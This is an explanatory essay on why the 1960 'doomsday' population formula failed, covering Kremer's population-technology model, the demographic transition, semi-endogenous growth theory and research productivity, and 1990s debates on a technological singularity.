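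The results are different for hunter-gatherers. According to surveys that *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) cites, the risk of food shortages predicts their toolkits better than population density does, and more than two-thirds of all tests of the population hypothesis have failed to support it. Even the tests that do support it are hard to interpret, because better tools can feed more people, so in a Malthusian world population and technology should each affect the other.

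In the 2019 study's paper-plane experiment, participants who could see one earlier participant's design made planes that flew further over successive "generations", while those who could see two or four designs did not improve. The researchers suspected that several designs were too much to remember at once. Making paper planes is very different from inventing agriculture, but the result undermines the assumption that more examples always help. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025) cites theoretical work in which how people are connected matters more than how many there are. Kremer's equation leaves out these connections and treats the whole world as one pool of ideas, on the grounds that fire, iron tools and domestic dogs had thousands of years to spread.

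An older objection is that China and India had enormous populations but did not lead the industrial world. Simon argued that poor countries can educate fewer people, and that institutions matter too. He quoted David Hume, who thought that a single vast empire slowed the sciences in China while rivalry among small states helped them in Europe.

Kremer replied that countries use each other's inventions, so a country's technology needn't reflect its own size. Belgium was richer than Zaire despite having fewer people, because it was better able to use others' inventions. He also accepted that poverty might make people less inventive, so a country that became more crowded for reasons other than better technology could end up with fewer inventions in total. But with land's share of output at one-third, this would happen only if inventiveness rose faster than the cube of income. And in his model,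 population grows in the long run because technology has improved, so income stays the same and the additional people are no less inventive than their ancestors.

He also considered whether technology might have accelerated by itself, with each advance making the next one easier and population growth being a result rather than a cause. To match the historical pattern, a doubling of technology would have to make its growth eight times as fast. Technology had roughly doubled since the Second World War, but its growth had not sped up by anywhere near that much.

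Kremer's reply about institutions is less convincing. He agreed that they could be the main cause of differences between countries, or of changes over a few centuries, but he expected their effects to average out over very long periods as long as they were independent of population. They may not have been independent, since writing, cities, schools and secure property all became more common as the population grew, and each probably made people more inventive. If larger populations brought these institutions about, they are part of the feedback between population and technology, and Kremer's conclusion still holds in a broader form. But if the institutions had other causes, the effect he attributed to population includes some of theirs.

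## When and why did population growth slow down?

In the estimates where Kremer found acceleration, population growth peaks in the 1960s. World population grew by an average of 1.82% a year in the 1950s, 2.02% in the 1960s, which was faster than in any earlier period, 1.86% in the 1970s and 1.81% in the 1980s. Ten-year averages can't identify the year of the peak. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, places it in the early 1960s, according to UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), while Johansen and Sornette put it around 1970. Growth has since slowed to about 1% a year. At that rate the population doubles every 70 years, compared with every 35 at the peak.

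In the doomsday equation, the growth rate must keep rising as long as the population does. Von Foerster and colleagues had fitted this relationship to two thousand years of population estimates, but it broke down within about a decade of their paper, when the growth rate stopped rising while the population continued to grow.

### Where the numbers stand now

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* estimates the world population at 8.2 billion in 2024 and forecasts a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, followed by a slight decline to 10.2 billion by 2100. Women now have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990. According to the German demographer Frank Swiaczny in dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*, the average was four in the mid-1970s and is about 2.2 today.

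Without migration, a population needs about 2.1 births per woman to keep its size in the long run. The figure is above two because some girls die before they can become mothers and because slightly more boys than girls are born. More than half of all countries are below that level, and the population has already peaked in 63 countries and areas, which have 28% of the world's people.

The world's population keeps growing because past growth left many young people. The United Nations expects the number of women aged 15 to 49 to rise from nearly 2 billion to about 2.2 billion in the late 2050s, so births will outnumber deaths for decades even if each woman has few children. This momentum accounts for 79% of the increase expected by 2054, or about 1.4 billion people.

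Forecasters have lowered their population projections. The United Nations (2024) now expects 700 million fewer people in 2100 than it did a decade earlier, and it has raised the probability of a peak this century from about 30% to 80%. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect an earlier peak, at about 9 billion around 2056 if present trends continue. They think world fertility is probably below replacement in 2026. Their study, described in APN's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения*, found that fertility was falling in 219 of 236 countries, with no sign of levelling off in any of them.

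### Why did the formula look right until the 1990s?

For more than thirty years, the doomsday formula seemed, if anything, to underestimate the world's population. In July 1975 *Science* published "Is Doomsday on Target?" by the mathematician James Serrin, when the population was about 12% above the formula's prediction. Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in September 1987. The population had reached 5 billion that July, compared with the 4.7 billion the formula predicted.

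| Year | 1960 formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Formula's error | Constant growth at the 1950s rate (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | −8% | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | −11% | 4.3 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | −6% | 5.2 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | +13% | 6.3 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | +240% | 9.0 |

The actual figures up to 1990 are Kremer's. Those for 2000 and 2020 are interpolated between the years when the population reached 6 billion (1999), 7 billion (2011) and 8 billion (2022), as listed in TRT Haber's *Türkiye, dünyanın en kalabalık 18. ülkesi oldu* (2026).

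The 1960 curve did not pass exactly through the most recent estimates, and the true population started out 8% above it. The gap widened in the 1960s, when the population grew by 2.0% a year and the formula predicted only 1.6%. In the 1970s both rates were about 1.9%. In the 1980s the formula predicted 2.4% and the actual rate was 1.8%, so the gap shrank, but it did not close until the mid-1990s. Umpleby could therefore write that the population was "still ahead of schedule" two decades after its growth rate had started to fall. Comparing growth rates instead of totals would have revealed the problem several years before his article.

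MacEachern, in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), writes that the population fell behind the predicted curve around 1993. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds that it was still ahead in 1994. They hardly disagree, since the actual population was within a few percent of the curve in both years.

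After that, the formula's predictions quickly became inaccurate. It predicted 8 billion people by late 2003, 19 years before the world reached that number. By 2016 it required the population to double every five years (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*).

The formula's long success is weaker evidence for acceleration than it seems. The last column of the table starts from the actual population in 1960 and assumes that it keeps growing at the rate of the 1950s. This exponential has the advantage of the right starting figure, but it is also more accurate than the formula in every later row, with errors of only 2% or 3% up to 2000. Growth had stopped accelerating. The formula came close to the right totals for a few decades because its low starting figure offset its excessive acceleration.

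### Longer lives, then smaller families

Population growth slowed because of what demographers call the demographic transition, which the United Nations describes as a "historic shift towards longer lives and smaller families". Longer lives usually come first. In a poor society without modern medicine, women have many children and many people die young, so the population grows slowly. Better food, sanitation and medicine then reduce the death rate. Families remain large for a generation or more, and the population grows fast until birth rates fall too.

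Suppose a country has 40 births and 38 deaths a year for every 1,000 people, so its population grows by 0.2% a year. If deaths fall to 15 and births stay at 40, growth rises to 2.5%. If births then fall to 17, growth returns to 0.2%. The peak is temporary because the death rate can't fall forever. Once it stops falling, growth can accelerate only if women have more and more children.

In 1960 much of the world was at the fast-growing stage. Death rates had fallen rapidly in many countries while birth rates remained high (Gibbs 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). Von Foerster and colleagues used only population totals, so they could not tell a temporary surge from a permanent acceleration.

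Population growth slowed because the birth rate fell, to slightly less than half its 1960 level. Famine or crowding would have slowed growth by raising the death rate, but life expectancy rose to 73.3 years in 2024, 8.4 years more than in 1995, according to the United Nations.

The birth rate has fallen by about half, almost exactly the reduction that von Foerster and colleagues called for. There were about twice as many births as deaths in 1960, so this would have roughly stopped population growth if the death rate had stayed the same. Growth hasn't stopped yet because the death rate fell as well. The growth rate is also down by about half, so the death rate must have roughly halved too.

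### An acceleration that ends in prosperity

The simple version of Kremer's model can't produce a slowdown, because it assumes that every gain in output immediately leads to more people. His extended version drops that assumption and makes population growth a function of income, n(y). At very low incomes, n(y) is negative because so many people die, and at income ȳ it is zero. Above ȳ, it rises with income to a maximum at y*, and then falls.

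Income can no longer stay fixed. To keep it constant, the population p would have to grow at the rate g·p/(1−a), as in the simple version. That required rate goes up as p grows. But the population grows faster only when people are better off, so income has to creep up as well. This can continue only until income reaches y*, where population growth is as fast as it can be. Once

g·p/(1−a) > n(y*)

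the population can't keep up with technology. Income then rises faster, and because it is now above y*, each further increase in income slows population growth.

If a is two-thirds and population can grow by at most 2% a year, the rate reached in the 1960s, technological progress of about 0.7% a year is enough to break the Malthusian link.

Kremer could not solve the extended equations exactly, so he drew a phase diagram, a chart showing which way population and income move from each combination of the two. From every starting point, the economy reaches a region where both are rising, and income eventually passes y*. Income can't settle below y* because a growing population would keep adding inventors and speeding up technology until income rose again. The acceleration thus ends itself by raising incomes and lowering fertility, rather than through overpopulation and environmental collapse.

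The very long-run outcome depends on how the population changes at very high incomes. If it keeps shrinking, it eventually approaches zero. If its growth falls to zero quickly enough, it can settle at a constant size. If it keeps growing, and each invention still improves technology by a given percentage, income growth accelerates without limit. Current forecasts of a declining population point toward the first outcome, although nobody knows how people will behave at incomes far above today's.

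Kremer showed how prosperity could end the acceleration, but he assumed the decisive step, that richer people have fewer children. He had good reason to, because surveys of earlier studies had found that population growth rose with income over most of history and that fertility fell with income in recent times. But the slowdown was already in his data when he wrote in 1993, so his model explains it after the fact.

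Recent figures also suggest that income is only part of the explanation. PLN Pskov's *Рождаемость в мире впервые опустилась ниже уровня воспроизводства населения* reports, citing a study by Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, that women have an average of 1.51 children in Mexico and 1.45 in Tunisia, fewer than the 1.57 of non-Hispanic white women in the United States. Yet output per person is 28% of the American level in Mexico and 18% in Tunisia. Fertility has fallen to 1.01 in Colombia and 0.87 in Thailand. If income alone determined fertility, women in all four countries should have more children than women in the United States.

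### Fewer children, more schooling

Kremer mentioned several other reasons why development might lower fertility. When wages rise, parents give up more income for the time they spend on children, and they may want to spend more on each child's education. He also cited a 1992 paper by the economists Oded Galor and David Weil on the value of women's time. When women's wages rise relative to men's, a household gives up more income for each child that a mother stays home to raise.

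Galor and Weil developed a fuller theory in *Population, Technology, and Growth* (2000). In their model, parents care about both how many children they have and how much those children will be able to earn. Rapid technological change makes old skills obsolete and schooling helps people adapt, so faster progress makes education more valuable. Parents respond by having fewer children and educating them better.

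Technological progress also makes parents richer, which lets them have more children. Near subsistence, this effect is stronger than the effect of schooling, so families grow and population growth speeds up. Once parents are comfortably above subsistence, they devote a fixed share of their time to children, however rich they become. If that share is 30% and each child takes 10% of a parent's time, the parent can raise three children. If schooling increases the time per child to 15%, the parent can raise only two.

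In the model, better-educated people then invent more, and faster invention makes education even more valuable. So the demographic transition doesn't necessarily end the feedback between people and technology, because more schooling per child can take the place of more children.

This theory fits countries like Mexico and Tunisia better than a rule based on income alone does. Families there are much poorer than American families, but they face many of the same new technologies and may have similar reasons to educate their children. This is only a plausible interpretation, because contraception and city life spread during the same decades, and comparing national averages can't separate their effects from those of schooling.

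### Replacing the infinity

By the 1990s, a credible model of world population had to explain both the acceleration and the slowdown. Cohen proposed one in *Population Growth and Earth's Human Carrying Capacity* (*Science*, 1995). He started from the logistic curve, in which growth stops at a ceiling, but let the ceiling change as the population grew. Growth is faster than exponential if each additional person raises the ceiling by more than one person, and exponential if each raises it by exactly one. If each raises it by less, the population catches up with the ceiling and stops growing.

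Cohen then assumed that each additional person contributes less as more people share the same resources. Under this assumption, population growth first accelerates and later slows, without the population ever becoming infinite. The coalitions in the 1960 paper could fit this model, but only as a phase. Growth in the accelerating phase gives little warning of when the next person's contribution will fall below one, so the model explains the slowdown better than it predicts it.

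The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza kept the hyperbola and changed only its final stretch. In hyperbolic growth, the number of people added each year is C/(t_s − t)², where C is a constant and t_s is the date of the singularity. In 1996 Kapitza added another constant to the denominator:

dN/dt = C/((t_s − t)² + w²)

The constant w is measured in years. Centuries before t_s it hardly matters, and growth is close to hyperbolic. Near t_s it keeps the denominator from reaching zero, so the annual increase peaks at C/w² and then declines. The population levels off at πC/w, exactly twice its size in the peak year. Kapitza expected that peak around 2007, when there were about 6.7 billion people, which implies a final population of more than 13 billion, far above current forecasts.

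Yakovenko found a more basic problem with Kapitza's formula, which puts the peak in annual population increase at the date when the earlier hyperbola would reach infinity. Yakovenko's own hyperbola puts that date at 2030, but the annual increase peaked well before then. Kapitza later moved his date back to 2000, but the increase was already declining by that time.

Yakovenko's alternative makes the population itself peak at t_s:

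N = C/√((t_s − t)² + w²)

With t_s at 2030 and w at 32 years, the formula predicts that the population will peak at 8.23 billion and then fall as fast as it rose, to 5.8 billion by 2062. This forecast already looks wrong, because it implies growth of only about 0.4% in 2026, less than half the actual rate. The current UN estimate of 8.3 billion, reported by dpa-AFX, is also above the predicted maximum, though Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower. The symmetry between the rise and the decline comes from the choice of formula, and nothing known about births and deaths supports it.

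His evidence that growth was hyperbolic only from about 1700 to 2000 is more persuasive. He plotted 1/N against time, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line falling to zero, so departures from it are easy to see. Between 10,000 and 3000 BCE the population grew roughly exponentially, taking about three thousand years to triple. Growth then accelerated gently until 1700. If the population had stayed on that curve, it would be only 0.8 billion today and would not reach infinity until 3130.

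If that curve is right, a forecast by Elizabeth I would have missed the 1960 paper's date by more than a thousand years, even with accurate data, rather than by the 110 years the paper gave. The early population figures are reconstructions, so the dates when one growth pattern replaced another are uncertain. But Kremer's long-period averages also show that growth before 1600 accelerated more slowly than a hyperbola requires. The slowdown therefore seems to have ended a pattern that had lasted about three centuries rather than two millennia.

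Yakovenko's explanation for the change around 1700 is less secure. He argues that industry and fossil fuels played a role, citing the fact that from then until 2000, atmospheric carbon dioxide rose by about 17.7 parts per million for each additional billion people. But both quantities rose throughout the period, and a growing population burns more fuel whatever the reason for its growth.

### The date passes

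Friday, 13 November 2026 passed with about 8.3 billion people alive. Cohen told Gibbs that people have chosen to have fewer children, a possibility von Foerster had left out.

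## Why did growth in income per person not take over the acceleration?

Economic growth could have kept accelerating even as population growth slowed. In Kremer's model, the pace of technological progress depends on the number of people, which has nearly tripled since 1960, so technology should now be improving nearly three times as fast as it was then. Incomes should be rising faster still, since families no longer turn most of the gain into additional children, but income growth has not sped up as the model predicts.

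### Two centuries at 1.7%

The best place to look for an acceleration is an economy at the technological frontier, because countries behind it can grow quickly for a while by adopting what others have invented, as Japan did. The United States has long been near the frontier, and its income per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, with what Roodman calls "remarkable steadiness". At that rate, income per person rises about 29-fold in two centuries. If it had followed the growth equation with a scale effect of 0.55, a 29-fold rise would have multiplied its growth rate by more than six.

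Growth in the American economy as a whole has slowed. The population grew by 2.9% a year in the 1820s but by 0.7% in the 2010s. Adding 1.7% a year for growth in income per person gives total growth of about 4.6% in the 1820s and 2.4% in the 2010s. The International Monetary Fund's latest forecast is 2.3% for both 2026 and 2027.

World output grew by about 5% a year in the 1960s. From 2000 to 2019 it grew by an average of 3.7% a year, according to the IMF (2026). The IMF's October forecast, described in The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), is for growth to fall from 3.5% in 2025 to 3.1% in 2026, before rising to 3.4% in 2027. Slower population growth explains only part of the decline since the 1960s, because growth in world income per person also fell, from about 3% a year then to little more than 2% now.

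World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. If growth were accelerating with a scale effect of 0.55, the next doubling would take 13 years, which requires average growth of more than 5% a year. The war in the Middle East is holding growth back, and heavy investment in AI partly offsets this (Business Standard, *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook*, 2026). But the IMF's April outlook forecast medium-term growth of little more than 3%, so the IMF did not expect an acceleration after the war either.

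### Five times the researchers, the same growth

Around 1990, economists were developing theories in which growth should have accelerated. The best known is Paul Romer's. In his 1990 model, firms pay researchers to find new ideas, and each researcher is more productive the more ideas already exist:

dA/dt = δ·H·A

In the equation dA/dt = δ·H·A, A is the stock of ideas, H is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of δ·H. This is Kremer's equation with researchers in place of the whole population. A constant number of researchers produces a constant growth rate, and doubling their number permanently doubles it.

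Jones (1995) argued in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* that this prediction contradicts the record of the industrial economies. He observed that the number of American scientists and engineers working in research and development (R&D) had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s. According to Romer's equation, an economy that grew by 2% a year at the start of that period should have been growing by more than 10% at the end, but productivity growth had stayed flat.

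Jones generalized the argument in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (1995). American growth rates show no large, lasting changes, so the things that permanently affect growth must have either stayed about the same or changed in ways that cancelled out. Yet some obvious candidates changed a great deal. The share of American workers employed in R&D tripled between 1950 and 1993, as Jones (2002) reports, and the share of adults who had finished high school rose from less than 25% in 1940 to more than 80% in 1993.

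### Jones's research equation

Jones kept most of Romer's model and changed the equation for research:

dA/dt = g·L^λ·A^φ

L is the number of researchers and g is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. If λ is 0.75, they make only 68% more, because some of them work on the same problem.

The exponent φ describes how existing knowledge affects the next discovery. A positive φ means that old ideas help researchers find new ones. A negative φ means that researchers have already made the easiest discoveries, and the rest take more work. Romer's equation has φ at exactly 1, whereas Jones assumed that it is below 1. Dividing by A shows why that matters:

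growth rate of A = g·L^λ / A^(1−φ)

When φ is below 1, the denominator grows as technology advances, so the same number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. The growth rate can stay constant only if the numerator grows as fast as the denominator. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, the numerator grows at λn. The denominator grows at (1−φ) times the growth rate of A. Setting the two equal gives

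long-run growth rate of A = λn/(1−φ)

Suppose that λ is 1, φ is −2 and the number of researchers grows by 3% a year. Technology then improves by 3%/3, or 1% a year. If a government doubles the number of researchers overnight, and the number then continues to grow by 3% a year, technological progress jumps to 2% a year. But faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner. After 25 years, progress has slowed to 1.3% a year, and it eventually returns to 1%, by which time technology is 26% more advanced than it would otherwise have been.

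If the number of researchers stops growing, technological progress keeps slowing. If technology starts out growing at 1% a year, it takes 233 years to double and another 1,867 to double again. This is the growth equation from the doomsday debate with a scale effect of −3, so each doubling takes eight times as long as the last instead of half as long.

Economists call this kind of growth semi-endogenous. Researchers produce it, but its long-run rate depends on population growth because the share of people who work in research can't rise forever. Economists still use this approach in new models. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), for example, adds it to a standard model of saving and investment and finds that more saving or research spending raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate.

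As Kremer showed, this equation still produces acceleration in a Malthusian economy if φ is 0, because each 1% improvement in technology increases the number of inventors by about 3%. When families stop having more children as output rises, the numerator loses its main source of growth.

### How much harder is research getting?

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tried to measure φ. They treated growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, or the percentage growth that each researcher produces. To count researchers, they divided R&D spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. They applied the method to the whole American economy, individual firms and particular technologies.

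Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Keeping that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity fell by about 7% a year. For the American economy as a whole, they found that research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, or more than 5% a year.

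The table's figures come from a summary of their work in Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, except the economy's figure in the last column, which comes from Roodman. The last column is the growth of research effort divided by the growth of the technology. This ratio equals 1−φ if λ is 1.

| Case | Annual progress | Rise in research effort | Growth in effort per 1% of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
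| Density of computer chips, 1971–2014 | 35% | 18-fold | 0.2% |
| Yields of major US crops, 1969–2009 | 1.5% | 6-fold to 24-fold | 3% to 5% |
| US economy since the 1930s | slowing | about 20-fold | 3% |

Computer chips, the most famous example of ideas getting harder to find, are the mildest case by this measure. Research effort on chips rose enormously because progress was so fast. For the economy as a whole, every 1% of progress makes the next 1% take about 3% more research, so φ is about −2, the value in the example above.

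Some critics object to measuring progress in percentages, a choice that the OECD places at the centre of the dispute. If ten plant breeders add one bushel per acre every year, the percentage growth in yields falls even though the breeders achieve as much as ever. In Jones's equation, this is the case where φ is 0, and the last column of the table would show exactly 1%. The objection holds for chips, since each researcher now adds far more transistors than in 1971. But a figure of 3% means that researchers are adding less even in absolute terms, so the objection can't explain the results for crops or for the economy.

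An estimate of −2 is also a problem for Kremer's account of the past. In a Malthusian economy where a 1% improvement in technology supports 3% more people, the number of inventors would grow only as fast as research became harder, so growth would be exponential and would not accelerate. For growth to have accelerated, either ideas must have been easier to find in earlier centuries, or something besides the number of people, such as schools or cities, must have made the feedback stronger.

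### Ideas or markets?

Bloom and colleagues inferred ideas from productivity rather than counting them directly, so anything that keeps a good idea from raising productivity looks like a shortage of ideas. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) linked census records of American firms to patents from 1977 to 2021 to test separately whether R&D still produces patents and whether patents still go with growth.

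Patents per dollar of R&D rose, and so did "breakthrough" patents per dollar, which differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones. In the late 1970s, a firm that doubled its R&D spending could expect about 20% more patents. By the 2010s it could expect about 40% more. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken. The decline was instead in the growth that neither patents nor the firms' other measured characteristics could explain, especially after 2002.

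The essay in Asterisk attributes the decline to markets. It cites evidence that more productive firms no longer take customers from less productive ones as readily, so good ideas spread through the economy more slowly. If that is right, better competition policy would do more for growth than more research.

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) offer another explanation in *The rising returns to R&D*. They found that in American manufacturing between 1976 and 2018, R&D became much more effective at raising a firm's output. But rivals' R&D also became more effective and made each firm's knowledge obsolete sooner, so firms have to do more research to stay where they are.

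These studies weaken the claim that researchers are running out of ideas, but they give much less support to the prediction of accelerating growth. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents are only some of the ideas that matter. Their data also begin in 1977, whereas Bloom and colleagues found research productivity falling from the 1930s onward. Fort and colleagues also suggest that firms may be learning less from each other's inventions. If so, the economy as a whole, which is what Jones's equation describes, would gain less from each researcher even if every laboratory were as inventive as before.

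Research could also become harder within each field while new fields keep opening. In *The Life Cycle of Ideas* (2026), Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues sorted more than 300,000 economics articles from 1950 to 2020 into 90 topics. A topic's share of new articles typically rose, peaked and declined, while the total number of articles kept growing as newer topics replaced older ones. But the number of authors grew faster than the number of articles, by 4.7% a year compared with 3.2%. The researchers attribute at least part of this gap to authors publishing in a wider range of journals. The number of articles is also a poor measure of knowledge, and opening new fields has not been enough to make the economy grow faster.

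### What happens when the population shrinks?

If φ is −2 and λ is 1, income per person grows in the long run at a third of the rate of population growth. World population is growing by about 1% a year, so income per person should grow by about 0.3% a year, far below the 1.7% that the United States has averaged. Jones attributes the gap to growth having been above its long-run rate. He and the economist John Fernald estimate, in an abstract on the page *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, that up to 75% of American growth over the 50 years before 2014 may have been temporary. The temporary growth came from rising education and a growing share of people doing research, neither of which can continue forever.

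More research in China and India, or more women in science, could postpone the slowdown. Machines that do research could also postpone it, since they enter the equation in the same way as additional researchers.

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, considers a population that shrinks permanently, as it would if fertility stayed below replacement everywhere. If the population falls by 1% a year, the total years people live from now on will only equal what a population of today's size would live in 100 years. This limited amount of human effort produces a limited number of ideas, so income per person approaches a ceiling.

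Jones calculated the ceiling on income per person in an economy with a shrinking population, where income initially grows by 1% a year. With values of φ based on Bloom and colleagues' estimates, income ends up 60% to 90% higher than at the start. Even Romer's more optimistic equation gives a ceiling of 2.7 times the initial income. With a constant population, income would have no such ceiling, but its growth would become extremely slow. Jones calls the first outcome the "Empty Planet" result, because living standards stagnate while the population falls toward zero.

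He presents this as a possibility rather than a forecast, and it would be a long way off, because the United Nations does not expect the population to peak until the 2080s. Since less than 1% of American workers were in R&D in 1993, the number of researchers could also keep growing for decades after that peak. But the model reverses the 1960 prediction, in which population growth led to infinity in a finite time. When population growth turns negative in the model, income stays below a finite limit forever.

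### Is steady growth the real puzzle?

Roodman thinks economists have been trying to explain the wrong thing. Accelerating growth is easy to explain, because more output pays for more of everything that produces output, including research. Steady growth is difficult to explain, because standard models produce it only when the modeller sets some input to grow at a steady rate. In Jones's model, that input is the population.

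Roodman calls population a sensible choice, but it doesn't fit the American record very well. Population growth in the United States fell to a quarter of its earlier rate over two centuries, and growth in income per person didn't fall with it. Jones can reply that American firms use ideas from the whole world, and that the share of people in research rose while population growth fell. But these changes had to offset each other for a very long time to keep growth in income per person near 1.7%. Jones's 1995 test allowed for offsetting changes, but the model gives no reason to expect them.

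Roodman also argues that acceleration can coexist with ideas getting harder to find. He built a model in which output pays for capital, education, population and research. With the illustrative values he chose, a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises output by 10%, because the additional output pays for more machines, schooling and people, which raise output further. Spending on research also rises by 10%. Applying Bloom and colleagues' method to research spending instead of researchers, Roodman estimates φ at about −3, which means the next 1% of progress costs 4% more. Because spending rises faster than this cost, growth accelerates, and only a φ below −9 would prevent that.

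But that calculation assumes that population rises with output, which no longer happens in rich countries. If population stays constant and the rest of Roodman's example is unchanged, a 1% improvement in technology raises output by only about 2.6%. This is less than the 4% increase in the cost of further progress, so growth slows. Machines and schooling alone don't make the feedback strong enough. They would if φ were above about −1.6, and its true value is uncertain enough that this is possible.

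The example suggests why growth in income per person didn't continue the acceleration when population growth slowed, but it doesn't explain two centuries of growth at nearly the same rate. Roodman leaves open whether this steady period is a temporary interruption of the older acceleration or the beginning of a lasting slowdown.

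## Who gave up the prediction in the 1990s and 2000s, and who kept it?

Few people announced that they had stopped believing in ever-faster growth. The prediction combined three claims: that the world's population would explode, that technical change in general keeps accelerating, and that machines smarter than people would cause a sudden break. Census figures refuted the claim about population. But the best-known writers on a technological singularity in the 1990s based their case on computers, so they had no population forecast to give up. A smaller group, including several physicists, kept fitting curves that reach infinity but changed the data or the equation.

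### Vinge starts from computers

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, began speaking about his "singularity" in the 1980s, according to the economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. In his 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge based his prediction on a few decades of steady improvement in computer hardware. He expected this trend to lead to greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought the new intelligence might be a computer, a large network that "wakes up", a person closely linked to a machine, or a biologically improved human.

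Vinge expected progress to speed up, by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, but people can try out ideas in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials even faster would outpace people in the same way. He also described a future without smarter minds, in which engineers fail to automate the design of ever more complex hardware and improvement levels off in the early 2000s. People would probably remember it as a golden age, but it would also be "an end of progress". A singularity in his sense therefore required more than ordinary technical acceleration.

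Some readers merged the claims anyway. The Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on systems theory, notes that scientific discovery doubles about every 15 years and that this period is shrinking. It then attributes to Vinge the view that the period will reach zero, which would produce infinite knowledge in a finite time, but Vinge's essay contains no such calculation. By contrast, a 2011 blog post, *singularity as phase transition*, complains that Vinge never explored the mathematical meaning of von Neumann's word "singularity", and that models with a finite-time singularity had had almost no influence on people who think about a technological singularity.

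### Moravec finds the infinity and Kurzweil rejects it

The roboticist Hans Moravec did write down equations. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that each additional unit of knowledge, W, multiplies computer speed, V, by the same factor, so that V = e^W. If a fixed number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do the work instead, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed:

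dW/dt = V = e^W, so V = 1/(t_c − t)

This is the 1960 population formula with computers in place of people. When Moravec modeled people and computers contributing together, progress was steady at first, then looked exponential, and finally became infinite.

He considered V = e^W too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. But growth still reached infinity when he weakened the assumption, and stopped doing so only when speed was simply proportional to knowledge. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, reduced the problem to the growth equation with a scale effect of 1/n, which reaches infinity at time n. He was surprised that such a small scale effect was enough. If dx/dt = x·(1 + log x), x grows as a double exponential, which stays finite. If the logarithm is squared, x reaches infinity in finite time again.

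Members of the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology, were unimpressed. One of them, Hal Finney, pointed out that knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to computing power, because of diminishing returns and the difficulty of coordinating more and more computers. *Re: Hans Moravec*, a reply to Finney, called it a more serious problem that such exercises in effect reinvented fifty years of research on economic growth.

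The inventor Ray Kurzweil presented his version in a 2001 essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. In *Kurzweil's Law* (Kurzweil, 2004), he summarized his argument that evolution uses the methods produced by one stage to create the next, so its rate of progress increases exponentially. He regarded technology as a continuation of biological evolution. According to a summary of a 2005 talk, also called *Kurzweil's Law*, the rate of progress doubles about every ten years, and the next 90 years will bring changes equivalent to the last 10,000.

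The comparison with 10,000 years makes sense only if it means 10,000 imaginary years at today's rate of progress, not the 10,000 years that actually happened. If the rate doubles every ten years, the next 90 years contain about 7,400 years of progress at today's rate, which is close enough to 10,000, but the whole of the past adds up to only about 14 such years. In either case the doubling time is constant, so progress never becomes infinite.

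Kurzweil knew that a different assumption would make growth infinite. According to *singularity as phase transition*, he derived hyperbolic growth in an appendix to his 2005 book but dismissed it because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. He had taken the same position in a discussion with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg describes, arguing that a network's value to each user grows only logarithmically with the number of users. That leads to Moravec's double exponential, the fastest growth Kurzweil would accept.

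Kurzweil's own equations stay finite because he assumed that the resources for computing grow exponentially regardless of what happens to knowledge. Sandberg questioned this assumption. If better knowledge also increased those resources, the equations would have a finite-time singularity. Omitting this feedback is odd, since Kurzweil's law includes the observation that successful technologies attract more resources.

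### The argument of 1998

In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did. Vinge replied, and for two weeks in September anyone could join the debate on the Extropians list. The exchange suggests that even Vinge's admirers didn't agree on what he had predicted. When the magazine *Extropy Online* published the discussion, Alexander Chislenko called the concept highly controversial in his announcement (1998).

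In his own contribution to *comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), Hanson disputes the idea that smarter minds must improve themselves ever faster. The argument works only if making oneself 1% smarter stays equally hard, but people usually make the easiest improvements first, and the value of additional schooling eventually declines. Average IQ scores had risen for a century, but the rise had not sped up. Computers had made engineers more capable for decades, yet Moore's law had not accelerated, because their design problems became harder too.

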